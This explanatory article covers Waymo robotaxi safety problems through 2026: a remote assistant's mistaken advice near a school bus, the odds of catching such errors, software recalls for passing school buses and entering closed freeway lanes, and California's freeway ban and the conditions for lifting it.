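The car had done the right thing until human review led it to do the wrong one. Markey's office says the incident casts doubt on the companies' claim that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. The office also objects to Waymo's use of overseas assistants, who need a Philippine driving licence rather than an American one, but the assistant in this incident was working in the United States.

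Software can reject some kinds of bad advice more easily than others. If a remote assistant suggests a path through a cyclist, the software can reject it because the car's sensors detect the cyclist. But the software has little basis for rejecting a wrong answer about whether a bus's signals are active, because it requests that information when it is unsure.

Suppose the software estimates a 70 per cent chance that the signals are active, and assistants answer such questions correctly 98 per cent of the time. If an assistant answers "No", the chance falls to about 4.5 per cent. That might be low enough for a question about a parked van, but not for one about children crossing the road. The car could stay where it is or send the question to a second assistant. A second "No" would reduce the chance to about 0.1 per cent if the two assistants' errors were independent, which is doubtful when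 both are watching the same video.

One wrong answer isn't enough to estimate how often assistants make mistakes. Waymo records every interaction and measures its assistants on correctness and handling time, so it could calculate an error rate. After a mistake, Waymo suspends the assistant's certification and requires retraining.

Other Waymo cars had passed school buses because of their own software. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces the behaviour to a software release from August 2025. A car would stop for a bus, wrongly conclude that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drive on to clear the road. Waymo linked 12 citations to this fault and finished updating the fleet on 17 November 2025. That update could not prevent a remote assistant from misreading a scene and giving the wrong answer, as one did in Austin eight weeks later.

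In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the fix was adequate, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Most of the violations under review happened after Waymo said it had updated every car. Waymo says it has improved the cars' behaviour and has received no citations since March 2026. NHTSA will look for the causes of the later incidents, and its inquiry could show how many involved a remote assistant.

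### The freeway ban of November 2026

Some Waymo cars drove into closed freeway lanes because they failed to recognize the closures or gave them too little weight. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists six cars that drove past ramp closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix in April 2026, and seven that drove between cones into closed lanes near San Francisco on 18 May. Waymo stopped freeway trips and updated its software to help the cars recognize construction zones better and slow down near them. It also expanded what remote assistants could do once a car had entered a construction zone. Waymo began to resume freeway trips on 25 June.

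On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered a closed section of US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were running a traffic break on Interstate 280. Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that in a traffic break, patrol cars weave slowly across all lanes with their lights on to hold back the traffic behind them. An officer swerved in front of the Waymo car to slow it down.

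California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which had suspended Cruise's permits in 2023, barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling their operation there "an imminent hazard to public safety". The same day, Waymo suspended freeway rides in all five areas where it offered them (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). These included Phoenix, Miami and Austin, which are outside the department's authority. Rides on city streets continued.

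Waymo filed two recalls on 19 November, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. One covers cars that enter closed freeway lanes and keep driving, and Waymo was still working on the remedy when it announced the recall. The other covers junctions where police or other emergency workers direct traffic by hand. This second recall followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer's directions but then temporarily lost sight of the officer. Waymo had finished the software update for this recall on 6 November.

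Billy Riggs, a professor at the University of San Francisco, said in WFTV's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026) that automated cars can identify everything on the road but often "can't understand context". A person looking at the freeway would probably have understood the cones or the weaving patrol car. But if the software does not recognize a closure, it may not request help. Even if it does, a car at 65 mph covers about 950 feet in ten seconds, so advice that arrives "within seconds" may come after the car has passed the cones.

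California will lift the freeway ban when Waymo shows that it has taken effective action to correct the deficiencies. Potter (2026) reported in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the department wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. In June, Waymo had resumed freeway trips nine days after it began installing the update and four days before it finished. This time it needs the regulator's agreement to resume them in California. Meanwhile, it continues to test on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel, who can brake without waiting for a request if the software misses a closure.
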